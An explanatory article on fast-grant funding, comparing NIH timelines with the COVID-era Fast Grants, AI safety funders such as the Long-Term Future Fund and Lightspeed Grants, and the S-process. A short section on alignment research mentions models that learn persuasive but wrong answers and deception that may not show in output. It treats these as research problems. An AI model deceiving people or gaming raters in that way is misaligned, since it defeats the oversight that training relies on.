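# Fast-grant programmes for alignment research, including OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

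## What is a fast grant, and why would alignment research want one?

A fast grant is a research grant with a short application form and a promised decision within days or a few weeks. Public research agencies usually take most of a year to decide, and often longer. The format became widely known in April 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen, the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu launched Fast Grants, a programme for COVID-19 research. Other private funders then adopted the format for other subjects, including AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The most visible example in alignment is the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants programme, which OpenAI announced in December 2023.

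### Where the time goes in an ordinary grant

The speed of fast grants is usually compared with that of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal government's main agency for biomedical research. In a 2021 essay in the online magazine Future, the founders of Fast Grants wrote that, according to the NIH, applicants typically wait 200 to 600 days for a decision.

Official grant timelines leave out the time spent writing the application. For an R01, the NIH's standard grant for a project that a scientist proposes, writing takes more than three months, though not all of it full-time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 astronomers and psychologists who had sought US federal money and found that the average proposal took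 116 hours of the lead investigator's time and 55 hours of co-investigators' time. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed applicants to two UK research councils and found that lead applicants spent a median of 175 hours (25 seven-hour days). Only 9% of the applicants approached about this stage replied, so this figure is rough.

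Then the applicant waits for a deadline. NIH's *Standard Due Dates* lists three a year for new R01s, in February, June and October, so a scientist who has an idea the week after one of them waits nearly four months for the next. Staff then check the application for administrative requirements and assign it to an institute and a review group of outside scientists. The group meets four or five months after the due date, according to *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council* from NIAID, the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases. Three reviewers write critiques, and the group normally discusses about half of the applications. It now discusses only 30 to 35%, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), because more than 35,000 applications are under review for a single round.

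At about seven months, an advisory council considers the application and makes a recommendation, but NIAID makes the final decision. Between the recommendation and the decision, staff calculate how much money remains for the year, check for conflicts of interest and overlap with other grants, confirm that the project complies with rules on human participants and animals, and weigh it against the rest of the portfolio (NIH, 2026). A formal Notice of Award then serves as the contract, and the money goes to the scientist's university. Unsuccessful applicants generally get an automated message about 14 months after the council date, or about 21 months after they applied, though most will have guessed the result from their scores long before.

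The range of 200 to 600 days is still roughly right, though it now looks slightly optimistic. NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* gives 8 to 20 months, or about 240 to 600 days, from due date to award for an application that succeeds at the first attempt. In January 2017 NIAID put the lower end at 5 months. It was already giving the current range in December 2020, and it warns that it no longer updates all of its website regularly, so the range predates the disruption of the past two years. The NIH committed its money about 44 days behind its usual pace in fiscal 2025 and 42 days behind through early July 2026, according to WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). That lag is for the whole budget and can't simply be added to the wait for each application. But *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), an analysis of public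 grant records by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), found that the time from application to award had also grown.

Reading takes up very little of this time. Reviewers in the British survey by Pollitt and colleagues spent a median of five hours on an application. If three NIH reviewers each take that long, an application gets fifteen hours of individual reading during a wait of four or five months. Panel members do other work too (the British ones reported 33 hours of preparation per meeting, spread over many applications), but most of the wait is still for the next meeting. The longest and least predictable delay seems to come at the end, between the council meeting in month seven and the award one to thirteen months later.

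The work is a different matter from the wait, and applicants do most of it. Pollitt and colleagues put the average cost of one application, in everybody's time, at £24,445, or about 3% of the sum requested. Since only 23% of applications succeeded, they divided by the success rate to count the failures as well:

cost per pound awarded = (cost of one application ÷ sum requested) ÷ success rate ≈ 0.029 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 13%

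Applicants bore 89% of that. Under the formula, halving the success rate doubles the cost of each pound awarded, so a long form does the most harm in a competitive round.

It is less clear whether the hours are wasted. Von Hippel and von Hippel found no relation between the time a scientist spent on a proposal and its success, which suggests that much of the polishing does not improve the chance of funding. But 80% of the British applicants said that applying had sharpened their thinking to some degree, and someone has to design the study anyway.

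### Three measures of speed

"Fast" can refer to any of three quantities, and a programme may do well on one and badly on another.

| Measure | What it counts | Ordinary grant | Original aim of the COVID-era Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to apply | Work on the application up to submission | 116 hours for the lead investigator (US survey) | Under half an hour |
| Days to a decision | From submission to hearing the result | About 240 to 600 (NIAID, up to the award) | 2 |
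| Days to payment | From the decision to the arrival of the money | No separate figure | A few |

A two-day decision is of little use to a researcher whose university then takes three months to sign the contract, and an applicant who fills in a half-page form may still wait six months for a reply. Funders like to advertise how quickly they decide because they control that part of the process.

Other definitions are looser than the founders' 48 hours. *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023), which drew on interviews with funders and grantees, uses "rapid grants" for programmes with proposals of one to three pages, decisions within weeks or at most a couple of months, and prompt payment. The grants are mostly below $1 million. These funders save time by skipping steps. Several of the administrators Asparouhova interviewed avoid panels that seek agreement and look for a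 champion, one reviewer who strongly backs a project and will take the blame if it fails. Governments can skip steps too. The US National Science Foundation's RAPID grants, of up to $200,000 for urgent research, need no outside peer review, and the foundation makes some awards under RAPID and a sister scheme within a month, according to the Institute for Progress' *To speed scientific progress do away with funding delays*.

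### What alignment researchers work on

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to predict text, but this alone does not make it follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. A one-point lead means that about 73% of people would pick A, and a two-point lead about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

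All of this depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. Raters can easily judge a recipe, but they may miss a single security flaw hidden in ten thousand lines of code. If they approve the flawed code, training makes the model more likely to write code like it. Worse, they may score an answer that only looks right above a correct one that is hard to follow, so training can favour persuasive mistakes. Rating becomes harder as models become more capable than the raters. OpenAI calls the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people "superalignment", and in July 2023 it formed a team of that name to work on it.

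Fast grants have repeatedly supported three lines of research on this problem. One is weak-to-strong generalization, the study of how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker model's imperfect labels. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 80% of them right. Researchers train a much larger model on those labels and test whether it copies the small model's errors or classifies reviews more accurately. The small model stands in for a human supervisor who knows less than the system they supervise.

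Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge outputs that are too complex to judge unaided. For example, one model might summarise a 600-page report while another lists the claims in the summary that the report contradicts, with page numbers, so that a person only has to check those pages.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. A researcher might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a model writes French, suppress it, and see whether the model switches to another language. Researchers hope to do the same one day for something like deception, which may not be detectable from the output alone.

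### The argument over speed

The argument for fast grants in alignment starts from the pace of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and its successor model, GPT-4, in mid-March 2023. On NIAID's quickest schedule, a researcher who applied for a grant to study ChatGPT on the day it came out would have received the money at the end of July, more than four months after GPT-4's release. Some questions still matter after the model changes, and theoretical work may not be affected. But for experiments on a particular system's behaviour, a wait of 8 to 20 months can mean that the results describe a system nobody uses any more.

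Fast grants could also help newcomers. Alignment is a young field that draws people from machine learning, mathematics and elsewhere, and many of them have no record in it to show a panel. Beginners also spend longer on applications. In the British survey, applicants with one to three recent submissions spent a median of 21 days on an application, against 13 for the most experienced. A short form makes a first attempt quicker, though it does not guarantee success. Impetus Grants, a programme for research on ageing inspired by the COVID-era one, accepted 15% of applicants in its first round, according to figures that Asparouhova quotes. The rate was 26% for students and PhDs but only 9.6% for applicants from outside academia.

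Small teams have the clearest need for fast grants. A university laboratory can often pay a researcher's salary for a few months between grants, but three people in a rented office usually cannot. If they have to wait a year, they take other jobs. Yet a fast grant may only postpone the problem. Asparouhova found that recipients of rapid grants were thinking about their next source of money almost as soon as the first arrived, because the sums were small and the larger funders remained slow.

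Sceptics first question the comparison to COVID-19. In 2020 people were dying every day, and it was obvious that a month's delay could do harm. Alignment has no equally clear deadline. Those who expect very powerful AI soon think every month matters, while those who expect it later, or who doubt the danger, see less reason to give up careful review. *Not so fast with fast funding*, a 2022 article in *Accountability in Research*, accepts that fast funding worked during the pandemic but argues that wide adoption would have serious drawbacks, especially for transparency and equity. Even the founders of Fast Grants, writing in *Future*, did not recommend 48-hour decisions in all circumstances, and they acknowledged that they had put speed ahead of fairness.

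Results in alignment are also hard to judge. A laboratory can compare a new saliva test with a nasal swab and know within weeks whether it works. A method for supervising systems more capable than people has no such test until the systems exist, and success on today's models may not carry over. This weakens the usual defence of quick decisions, which is that a funder can make many cheap bets, see which ones pay off and choose better next time. Without a clear result there is not much to learn from. (A slow panel faces the same difficulty, so the objection tells against confidence in either method, and against the fast one only if longer deliberation really does pick better projects.)

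The most serious risk is probably that fast grants reinforce a bad research agenda. A reviewer with only an hour will recognise a good proposal more easily if the topic is familiar. If the funder has also published a list of preferred directions, applicants will tailor their proposals to it. In a small field, a few million dollars can then determine what a year's intake of students works on, and some of those students will review the next round. Champions offer some protection, since one enthusiast can rescue an unusual proposal that a panel would have rejected, but the funder chooses the champions too.

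## How did the COVID-era Fast Grants work, and what did they achieve?

In March 2020, as the first American lockdowns began, Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen learned that leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. The two men decided in a five-minute phone call to raise money themselves, according to *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist* (Stiffman, 2023). They opened Fast Grants to applicants about ten days after they had the idea. By the end of the year they and Patrick Hsu had raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

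### From the form to the money

Much of what Fast Grants needed already existed. Cowen ran Emergent Ventures, which made quick grants outside biomedicine, at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. He had also chaired Mercatus for 22 years, so he didn't need anyone's permission to run Fast Grants there. Stripe, Collison's payments company, provided software for applicants and reviewers. The founders reported in Future that, apart from the reviewers, four people ran Fast Grants part-time, and that Mercatus kept less than 3% of the money for overhead.

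The programme opened on 7 April 2020 with a little over $10 million from technology entrepreneurs and investors. Cowen announced it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures*. Grants ran from $10,000 to $500,000. Under the rules in Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, applicants had to lead a research group at an academic institution, need more money, and already be working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months. Given these limits, the founders expected a few hundred applications at most, but they received 4,000 in the first week.

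The application form was meant to take under half an hour, though Silvana Konermann, the Stanford biochemist who led the reviewers, said it might take up to an hour. Fast Grants promised decisions within 48 hours, but the first grants took five days because the reviewers wanted to see how strong the average application was before they chose any, according to Piper (2020), in *This new charity offers scientists coronavirus grants in 48 hours*.

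Borthwick (2022) reported in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* that one recipient, the Toronto paediatrician Jonathan Maguire, applied on 6 April, heard back on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. The first date is a day before the official launch, so it may be slightly off. Two weeks from application to payment is far shorter than the 8 to 20 months that an NIH grant takes, but much longer than the advertised two days.

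The grants came with few conditions. Recipients could have the money paid to themselves or to their university, which could take no more than 10% for overheads. They could change their plans as long as they kept working on COVID-19. They had to send a monthly update for six months, which could be a single paragraph, and post any resulting paper publicly when they submitted it to a journal.

When the founders opened a second call on 12 July, about three months after the first, they gave themselves 14 days to decide instead of the 48 hours they had originally promised. They explained that many of the obvious projects were already under way and the science had moved on, so a closer look at each proposal was more often worth the time.

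By 21 April the programme had made 67 awards and spent its first $12 million. The first call ended with 127 awards worth about $21 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The programme had made 176 awards by mid-August and over 260 by the end of the year, at an average of roughly $190,000 each.

### One enthusiast was enough

Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers and from leading universities and laboratories, read the applications. Each funded project had at least three reviewers, who did not have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported, and they worried more about missing important work than about looking silly.

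This rule picks different projects than averaging reviewers' marks does. For example, if three reviewers give one proposal marks of 5, 2 and 2 out of five and another 4, 4 and 3, a panel that averages the marks would prefer the second, at 3.7 against 3.0. Under the Fast Grants rule, the first has a champion in the reviewer who gave it a 5, while the second may have none.

The rule is also generous. If each reviewer falls for one application in ten, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three does so is

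1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

whereas all three would agree on only one application in a thousand. Yet Fast Grants funded about 4% of what it received (260 of 6,000). For a single champion to guarantee a grant at that rate, each reviewer could have championed only about one application in seventy. It is more likely that plenty of applications had a strong supporter and still lost. Cowen made the final decisions, so a good deal probably rested on his judgement and on how much money was left.

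The founders estimated that each reviewer gave perhaps 20 to 40 hours in total. Spread over the 6,000 or more applications, that comes to very little:

20 reviewers × 20 to 40 hours = 400 to 800 hours

400 to 800 hours ÷ 6,000 applications = 4 to 8 minutes per application

These minutes are the total for all the reviewers of an application. *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science*, a 2021 news article in *Nature*, reports that at least three people read every application, which would leave each of them between 80 and 160 seconds. But the founders claimed three readers only for the projects they funded, and Piper describes one reviewer receiving each new proposal, so the time was probably divided less evenly. If the second and third readers of the 260 winning applications spent half an hour each on every one, they used 260 hours in total, which would leave an average of one and a half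 to five and a half minutes for the first reading of each application.

Konermann told Piper that this was rigorous peer review, only faster. The time spent makes that doubtful, since reviewers for the British research councils spend a median of five hours on an application. "Triage by experts" seems a fairer description. In five minutes, a specialist can probably tell whether a well-known laboratory has a sensible proposal, especially from a form that took half an hour to write, but cannot check a trial's statistics. The founders doubted that more reviewing would have changed many of their decisions, but that claim needs evidence from other funders.

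The short form clearly saved applicants time. At half an hour to an hour each, 6,000 applications took 3,000 to 6,000 hours to write, or 12 to 23 hours for every grant awarded. Von Hippel and von Hippel found that lead investigators spent 116 hours on a US federal proposal. At that rate, 6,000 applications would have taken almost 700,000 hours, or about 2,700 for every grant.

### What the recipients said

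In 2021 the founders asked recipients what difference the money had made. Of those who replied, 64% said the work would not have happened without it, and 32% said it had sped the work up by a few months. The *Nature* article reports 80 respondents and 67% instead of 64%. With 80 people, the difference is two or three answers, so late replies might explain it.

Neither the founders nor *Nature* said how many recipients were invited to reply. If all 260 were, about three in ten replied, and about 51 of those gave the stronger answer. The true share of recipients who would give that answer could then be anywhere from 20%, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to 89%, if all of them did. It is presumably well inside that range, but scientists whose projects had gone well had more reason to reply, and anyone hoping for another grant had a reason to answer favourably.

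A bigger problem is that the founders surveyed only grant recipients. The survey was meant to show what would have happened to the research without the grant, and recipients could only guess at that. The founders had better evidence available in nearly 6,000 unsuccessful applications, many from scientists already working on COVID-19. They could have traced the applicants who had one strong supporter and narrowly missed a grant, and found out how many did the project anyway and how much later.

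They did not take the 64% at face value. They thought it quite possible that most recipients would have found the money eventually, and judged that the programme had brought some quite important work forward by perhaps six months. This is also a guess, and it is close to what people expected before there were any results. Applicants had told Cowen in the spring of 2020 that they might get money elsewhere in four to six months. The Audacious Project, one of the programme's donors, expected on its *Fast Grants* page that work would be sped up by as much as six to nine months.

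Some individual accounts are more persuasive than the percentages because they include a reason the fast grant was needed. John Bell, who develops cancer treatments from viruses in Ottawa, told Borthwick that he could not have used his cancer funding to work on a COVID-19 vaccine. With the fast grant he collected preliminary data that helped him win a major grant from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the national funder. Maguire's study of children and families later received money from the same agency. In both cases the fast grant supported the project until a slower funder could take over. It is more plausible that the grants prevented delays than that nobody else would ever have funded the projects.

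### A saliva test and an antidepressant

By mid-2021 about 356 papers credited Fast Grants, several of them highly cited. The founders also said that their grants to sequencing laboratories had helped increase US surveillance of new variants roughly sixfold around the start of that year. They acknowledged that the programme had not changed the timeline for vaccines, which mattered most, and that many of the grants did not appear to have produced useful results. The number of papers is weak evidence of what the money added, since most papers have several funders.

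One project that Fast Grants supported was SalivaDirect, a saliva-based COVID-19 test developed at the Yale School of Public Health. In the spring of 2020, the usual test needed a swab from the back of the nose, and hospitals were short of swabs and staff trained to take them. The Yale team could not get timely funding from its own school to work on a saliva test, although the university had an endowment of over $30 billion. With help from Fast Grants, the researchers compared saliva and swab samples from the same patients. Saliva samples detected the virus more often and more consistently, and when health workers collected their own samples, results varied less with saliva than with swabs. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised SalivaDirect for emergency use in August 2020.

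This was close to an ideal project for a fast grant. The team already had patients and a laboratory, the comparison was cheap, and other laboratories could use the result immediately. Fast Grants also funded a second group, in Toronto, to validate saliva testing. Paying for two attempts is reasonable when the answer is urgent and each may fail, though an ordinary panel might have called the second grant duplication.

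The other project is a drug trial. In June 2021 the founders wrote that an interim analysis suggested one common generic drug might cut hospitalisation by about 40%. They did not name the drug, but it was almost certainly fluvoxamine, a cheap antidepressant. Two months later Cowen reported the result in *New fluvoxamine results from McMaster University (and Fast Grants)* (2021) and called the trial a major investment made on very short notice.

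The trial, named TOGETHER, received the largest of all the Fast Grants. Its co-leader, Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada, already had a smaller one for summarising clinical evidence. In *One marginal Covid-19 and Fast Grants update* (December 2020), Cowen listed support for the drug from a promising trial with 152 patients, a large French observational study and related findings by two Fast Grants recipients, and said that the programme had funded a further effort. The best-known medical result therefore seems to have come from a large follow-on grant to a scientist the founders knew, for a drug that several studies had already identified as promising. This is good evidence for keeping money ready for follow-up research, but weaker evidence for choosing among unfamiliar applicants using a half-hour form.

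*Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* (Reis, Moreira-Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at 11 sites in Brazil that gave 741 high-risk patients 100 mg of fluvoxamine twice a day for ten days and 756 others a placebo. In the fluvoxamine group, 79 patients (11%) either spent more than six hours under observation in an emergency unit or went on to hospital, compared with 119 (16%) in the placebo group, a relative risk of 0.68 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.88). Doctors would have to treat about 20 such patients to prevent one from needing this care. There were 17 deaths on fluvoxamine and 25 on placebo, too few to show whether the drug saved lives.

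Weeks later, in December 2021, the NIH's treatment panel decided that it could not recommend for or against the drug, as Offord reported in *A Closer Look at the New Fluvoxamine Trial Data*. Among other things, the panel found the clinical relevance of the six-hour measure unclear. The measure can be defended because Brazilian hospitals were so full that patients who would normally have been admitted stayed in emergency units, and 87% of the events were hospitalisations in any case. But other trials were less encouraging.

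| Trial | Dose, twice a day | Patients in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil, 2021 | 100 mg | 1,497 | Less emergency and hospital care (relative risk 0.68) |
| STOP COVID 2, US and Canada | 100 mg | 547 | Stopped early: few cases and a smaller effect than expected |
| ACTIV-6, US, lower dose | 50 mg | 1,288 | No benefit found |
| ACTIV-6, US, higher dose, 2022–23 | 100 mg | 1,175 | No faster recovery; too few serious cases to judge the rest |

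The last trial found that fluvoxamine did not speed recovery. HealthDay's *Fluvoxamine Does Not Shorten Duration of COVID-19 Symptoms* (2023) gives a hazard ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference. The trial was less conclusive on serious illness. *A systematic review and meta-analysis, investigating dose and time of fluvoxamine treatment* lists 14 of 589 patients on the drug who needed hospital or emergency care, against 21 of 586 on placebo. The relative risk of 0.66 is almost the same as in Brazil, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 1.29, which is consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

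*The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) pooled six trials with 4,711 patients and found a relative risk of hospitalisation of 0.76, with an interval of 0.59 to 0.99. Much of the weight in that average comes from the TOGETHER trial. The analysis left out COVID-OUT, a trial of the lower dose that found no benefit, because some of its control patients took another drug that might itself have worked. The higher dose probably kept some high-risk, unvaccinated people out of hospital, though the reduction was probably smaller than the 40% in the founders' first report, and it probably does not help people recover sooner.

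Even a modest effect might have justified the grant. Mills told The Hospitalist that the whole trial, which covered nine treatments and some 4,000 patients, cost less than $8 million. Doctors in poorer countries could also prescribe a cheap pill while they waited for vaccines. Timing mattered too, because TOGETHER enrolled only unvaccinated patients, and by the time the higher-dose American trial began in August 2022, serious cases were too rare to repeat the test properly. Mills and his colleagues have since tested fluvoxamine and metformin in 399 adults with long COVID. *The Effect of Fluvoxamine and Metformin for Fatigue* (2026) reports that fluvoxamine reduced fatigue.

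Fast Grants also funded several drug trials in the United States, but very few took place because university ethics boards and other offices were slow to approve them.

### The critics and the founders' replies

Sceptics of rapid grants warned from the start that hurried reviewers would rely on reputation, and the Fast Grants awards did little to ease that concern. The founders had expected to give much of their money to scientists at less famous institutions, because they thought those at the most prestigious universities would easily find funding elsewhere. Instead, a large fraction went to people at the top twenty institutions, with Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of California, San Francisco among the main recipients.

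The founders replied that their scoring did not formally count an applicant's institution, and that many of these recipients had little or no other funding when they applied. The point about funding is a good one, but the point about scoring is weaker, because a reviewer with five minutes to read an application could be swayed by a famous name without formally scoring it. Mills, who admired the programme, thought it had succeeded because it found people with a record of being highly productive. The best laboratories may also have sent the best proposals, which could be tested by comparing the winners with everyone who applied.

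The programme's public list of recipients includes Hsu, one of its three founders, for research on biomarkers of COVID-19. The published rules do not cover how the programme handled conflicts of interest, whereas NIH staff check for them before making an award.

Shahar Avin, a philosopher at Cambridge, took the interest in the scheme as a sign of untapped potential in research, but told *Nature* that an important open question was whether the projects produced results as good as those from traditional funding. Nobody has compared the two directly for Fast Grants. Brian Nosek complained more broadly that attempts to improve science have had good intentions "but without good evidence" that they work. He has reason to be sympathetic to Fast Grants, since he runs the Center for Open Science, which received one, and sits on the board of an advocacy group whose largest donors are Collison and his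 brother.

Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, defended the slow funders, telling *Nature* that they have a much lower tolerance for failure because they spend taxpayers' money. Cowen has never proposed replacing them, and he acknowledged that NIH money supported much of the work on mRNA vaccines. He suggested to Piper that 5 or 10% of scientific grants, or maybe more, should work like Fast Grants. Ginther's objection is much weaker at that scale, because a public agency could absorb the failures.

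IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH* describes how the National Science Foundation was already making similar pandemic grants through RAPID and its sister scheme, which suggests that public funders can also be quick. Mills still doubted that large institutions would copy Fast Grants, because he thought it depended on leaders who wanted to disrupt the system.

### Why it worked in 2020

The emergency made it easier to choose projects. Everyone agreed on the problem, so reviewers could apply the six-month rule in minutes by asking whether a project could help by the autumn. The emergency also made funding mistakes easier to accept. When thousands of Americans were dying every day, wasting $190,000 was much less serious than getting a useful treatment half a year late.

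Quick review was also easier because the usual funders had left so much undone. The founders insisted that they had shown no special brilliance and had picked "the most obvious bets". For example, Addgene, a non-profit that supplies laboratories with essential biological materials, was critically short of money during the lockdowns, and the case for helping it did not need a long review. Such opportunities run out, so the founders allowed more time for review from July.

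Biomedicine also had many people who could judge the work. Virology and immunology are old fields with agreed methods, and Konermann could assemble 20 scientists who could recognise a plausible antibody study. They could disagree about which approach was best and still agree on what would count as success.

Finally, the recipients were established researchers with laboratories, staff, equipment and a university to receive the money, so a grant for a few months' work built on what they already had. The founders shut out newcomers by restricting the call to such people, but they also spared reviewers the slowest part of their job, which is judging whether an unknown applicant can do the proposed work.

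## How did AI safety funders try to decide quickly before OpenAI's call?

AI safety, which includes policy work, training and public campaigning as well as alignment research, was a small field in 2022 and 2023, and many people who wanted to work in it were students, independent researchers or tiny teams. Its funders therefore could not limit their grants to established scientists, as the COVID-era programme had. At least three funders tried to give applicants quick answers before OpenAI did. The most deliberate attempt was Lightspeed Grants, which the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure ran in the summer of 2023, when two earlier sources of quick money were in trouble.

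### A bankrupt funder and a growing queue

In early 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held an open call inspired by Fast Grants. Applicants got decisions within weeks. One rejected applicant, who had little reason to flatter the fund, praised the lack of red tape, the tolerance for failure and the quick answer. The applicant thought the call might do the most good by getting other funders to simplify their procedures, though this is only one person's view.

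FTX went bankrupt that November. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Researchers who had made plans after a quick approval had to look for other money. Those who had already been paid were safer, but a bankruptcy estate can try to recover money that a company gave away before it failed, as FTX's estate did when it sued Lightcone Infrastructure.

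Many grantees turned to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, especially from AI. The LTFF took applications all year round. The fund's report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. In that period, the fund paid out 327 grants worth $12.2 million, an average of about $37,000 each. It accepted 37% of applications, or half of those it did not reject at first glance.

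But applications were rising quickly, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Suppose a fund without deadlines receives 90 applications a month and its staff can evaluate 69. The backlog grows by 21 a month, so after six months 126 applications are waiting, and a new applicant waits almost two months before anyone opens her application.

The LTFF was also short of money. As donations to the field shrank, it raised its standard at the end of 2022. Under the new standard, it would have refused 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that still met the standard. An applicant could therefore persuade the evaluators and still have to wait for donations, however quickly the evaluators decided.

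Complaints about delay followed. JJ Hepburn, who had applied to several AI safety funders more than once, thought the LTFF had handled a large volume of slow decisions badly and should have returned to fixed rounds. He argued that deadlines stop people from putting off their applications and make it clear when rejected applicants may try again, and that rejection is easier to accept when everyone in a round faces the same standard. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's grantmakers, replied that many of its most valuable grants needed an answer very soon, and that some applications took far longer to evaluate than others. In a round, easy applications have to wait for the hard ones, which may themselves miss the cut-off.

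### What Lightspeed offered

Habryka also runs Lightcone, which maintains the online forum LessWrong. By 2023 he had spent more than five years making grants for the LTFF and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He thought application forms were needlessly complicated and that applicants often waited months without news. Donors made the delays worse by playing what he called donor chicken, in which each waits to see whether another will fund a project first.

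Lightspeed Grants combined a fixed round with a quicker route for urgent cases. Tallinn was the main funder, and the planned budget was $5 million. Anyone could apply for between $5,000 and $5 million using a form that Lightcone expected to take one to two hours. The call was open for 30 days, until 6 July 2023, and Lightcone promised decisions about a month later, around the start of August. Applicants who explained why they could not wait that long could ask for an answer within 14 days.

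Individuals could apply without an organisation, and the charity Hack Club could receive the money for them if needed. Lightcone held weekly online sessions where people who tended to overthink applications could fill them in together. The form asked for a rough budget, including self-employment taxes. One reader objected that nobody could work out their taxes in an hour or two. Habryka agreed that this would take some people longer and advised them to apply anyway.

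Lightspeed received about 600 applications. If each took the advertised one to two hours, applicants spent 600 to 1,200 hours, or 6 to 13 hours for each of the 95 grants awarded. That is even less than the 12 to 23 hours per grant in the COVID programme, mainly because Lightspeed funded a much larger share of its applicants.

### One person with a budget

The 14-day answer depended on what SFF calls speculation grants and Lightspeed called venture grants. A funder gives a trusted person a budget for small grants, which that person can make without anyone else's approval.

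Suppose Priya has $100,000 to give away. In mid-June a student writes that her stipend ends in two weeks and that she needs $10,000 to finish an experiment. Priya reads the application, calls the student's supervisor and approves the grant the same afternoon. In August the evaluators in the main round also review the grant. Priya gets more money to give away next time if they think well of it, and less if they think it was a waste.

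SFF also deducts the student's $10,000 from any grant it awards her in its main round. If SFF later decides that her project deserves $25,000, she gets the remaining $15,000. If it would have given her only $4,000, she keeps the $10,000.

This is the COVID-era programme's champion rule without the committee. It saves time because nobody has to wait for a meeting, and the retrospective check gives Priya a reason to be careful. But the check comes after the money has been sent, so it can improve only later grants. An applicant also has to interest one of a few people quickly. Lightspeed used SFF's existing grantors instead of recruiting its own, and more than 200 applicants asked for the quick route while staying in the main round. Habryka had warned at the start that a 14-day answer might often be a no.

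### How the S-process divides the money

Everyone else waited for the S-process, short for "simulation process", which SFF had developed with Habryka and others. Lightcone chose about five evaluators to read the applications, looking for general reasoning ability and networks that included people who knew the applicants or their referees. Each evaluator estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each project, given the money it already had. For example, a project's first $50,000 might pay for a researcher and be very valuable, while the next $50,000 might only buy nicer equipment.

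The funders in turn decided how much money each evaluator should direct. Software then worked out the grants, as in this invented case with one funder, two evaluators and three projects. The funder trusts Ana and Ben equally and gives each of them $60,000 to direct. They rate the value of each further dollar as follows:

| Project | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study | 10 for the first $60,000, then 1 | 9 for the first $40,000, then 3 |
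| Summer school | 2 | 7 for the first $40,000, then 1 |
| Newsletter | 6 for the first $20,000, then 1 | 1 |

1. The software first asks what each evaluator would do alone. Ana would spend all her $60,000 on the study. Ben would give the study $40,000 and the summer school $20,000.
2. Both want to pay for the study's first $40,000, so they split the bill. Each pays $20,000 of it and gets $20,000 back.
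3. Each spends the refund on whatever comes next on their own list. Ana gives $20,000 to the newsletter, and Ben gives another $20,000 to the summer school.
4. These new choices do not overlap, so there is nothing more to refund and the process stops. If they had overlapped, the software would have repeated the last two steps until the refunds ran out.

The study ends up with $60,000, the summer school with $40,000 and the newsletter with $20,000. If Ana and Ben had written cheques without talking to each other, the study would have received $100,000, which is $40,000 more than Ana thought it could use well and $60,000 more than Ben did, and the newsletter would have received nothing. Evaluators also have no reason to play donor chicken, where each waits for the other to fund a project, because whoever goes first pays only a share of the cost.

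The newsletter was funded even though Ben saw almost no value in it. SFF intends such outcomes, as the process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The COVID-era programme was similar in this respect, though its reviewers were specialists in the subject and Lightspeed's were generalists.

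An evaluator could still cheat by giving a low rating to a project that others are sure to fund and spending the money on a personal favourite. The main safeguard is that the funder decides last. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation published by Chen, Habryka explained that a funder can read the evaluators' reasoning, see what another million dollars would pay for, and then cut an evaluator's share or withdraw entirely. This makes the process attractive to funders, but applicants cannot be sure of any money until the funders have made their final adjustments.

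### What happened in the summer of 2023

| | Promised in June 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $5 million | $9.62 million recommended |
| Size of grant | $5,000 to $5 million | $1,000 to $493,000, with a median of about $55,000 |
| Urgent answers | Within 14 days | Kept, by Habryka's account; an email of 29 July casts some doubt on this |
| Ordinary answers | Around the start of August | Some went out on 8 August |

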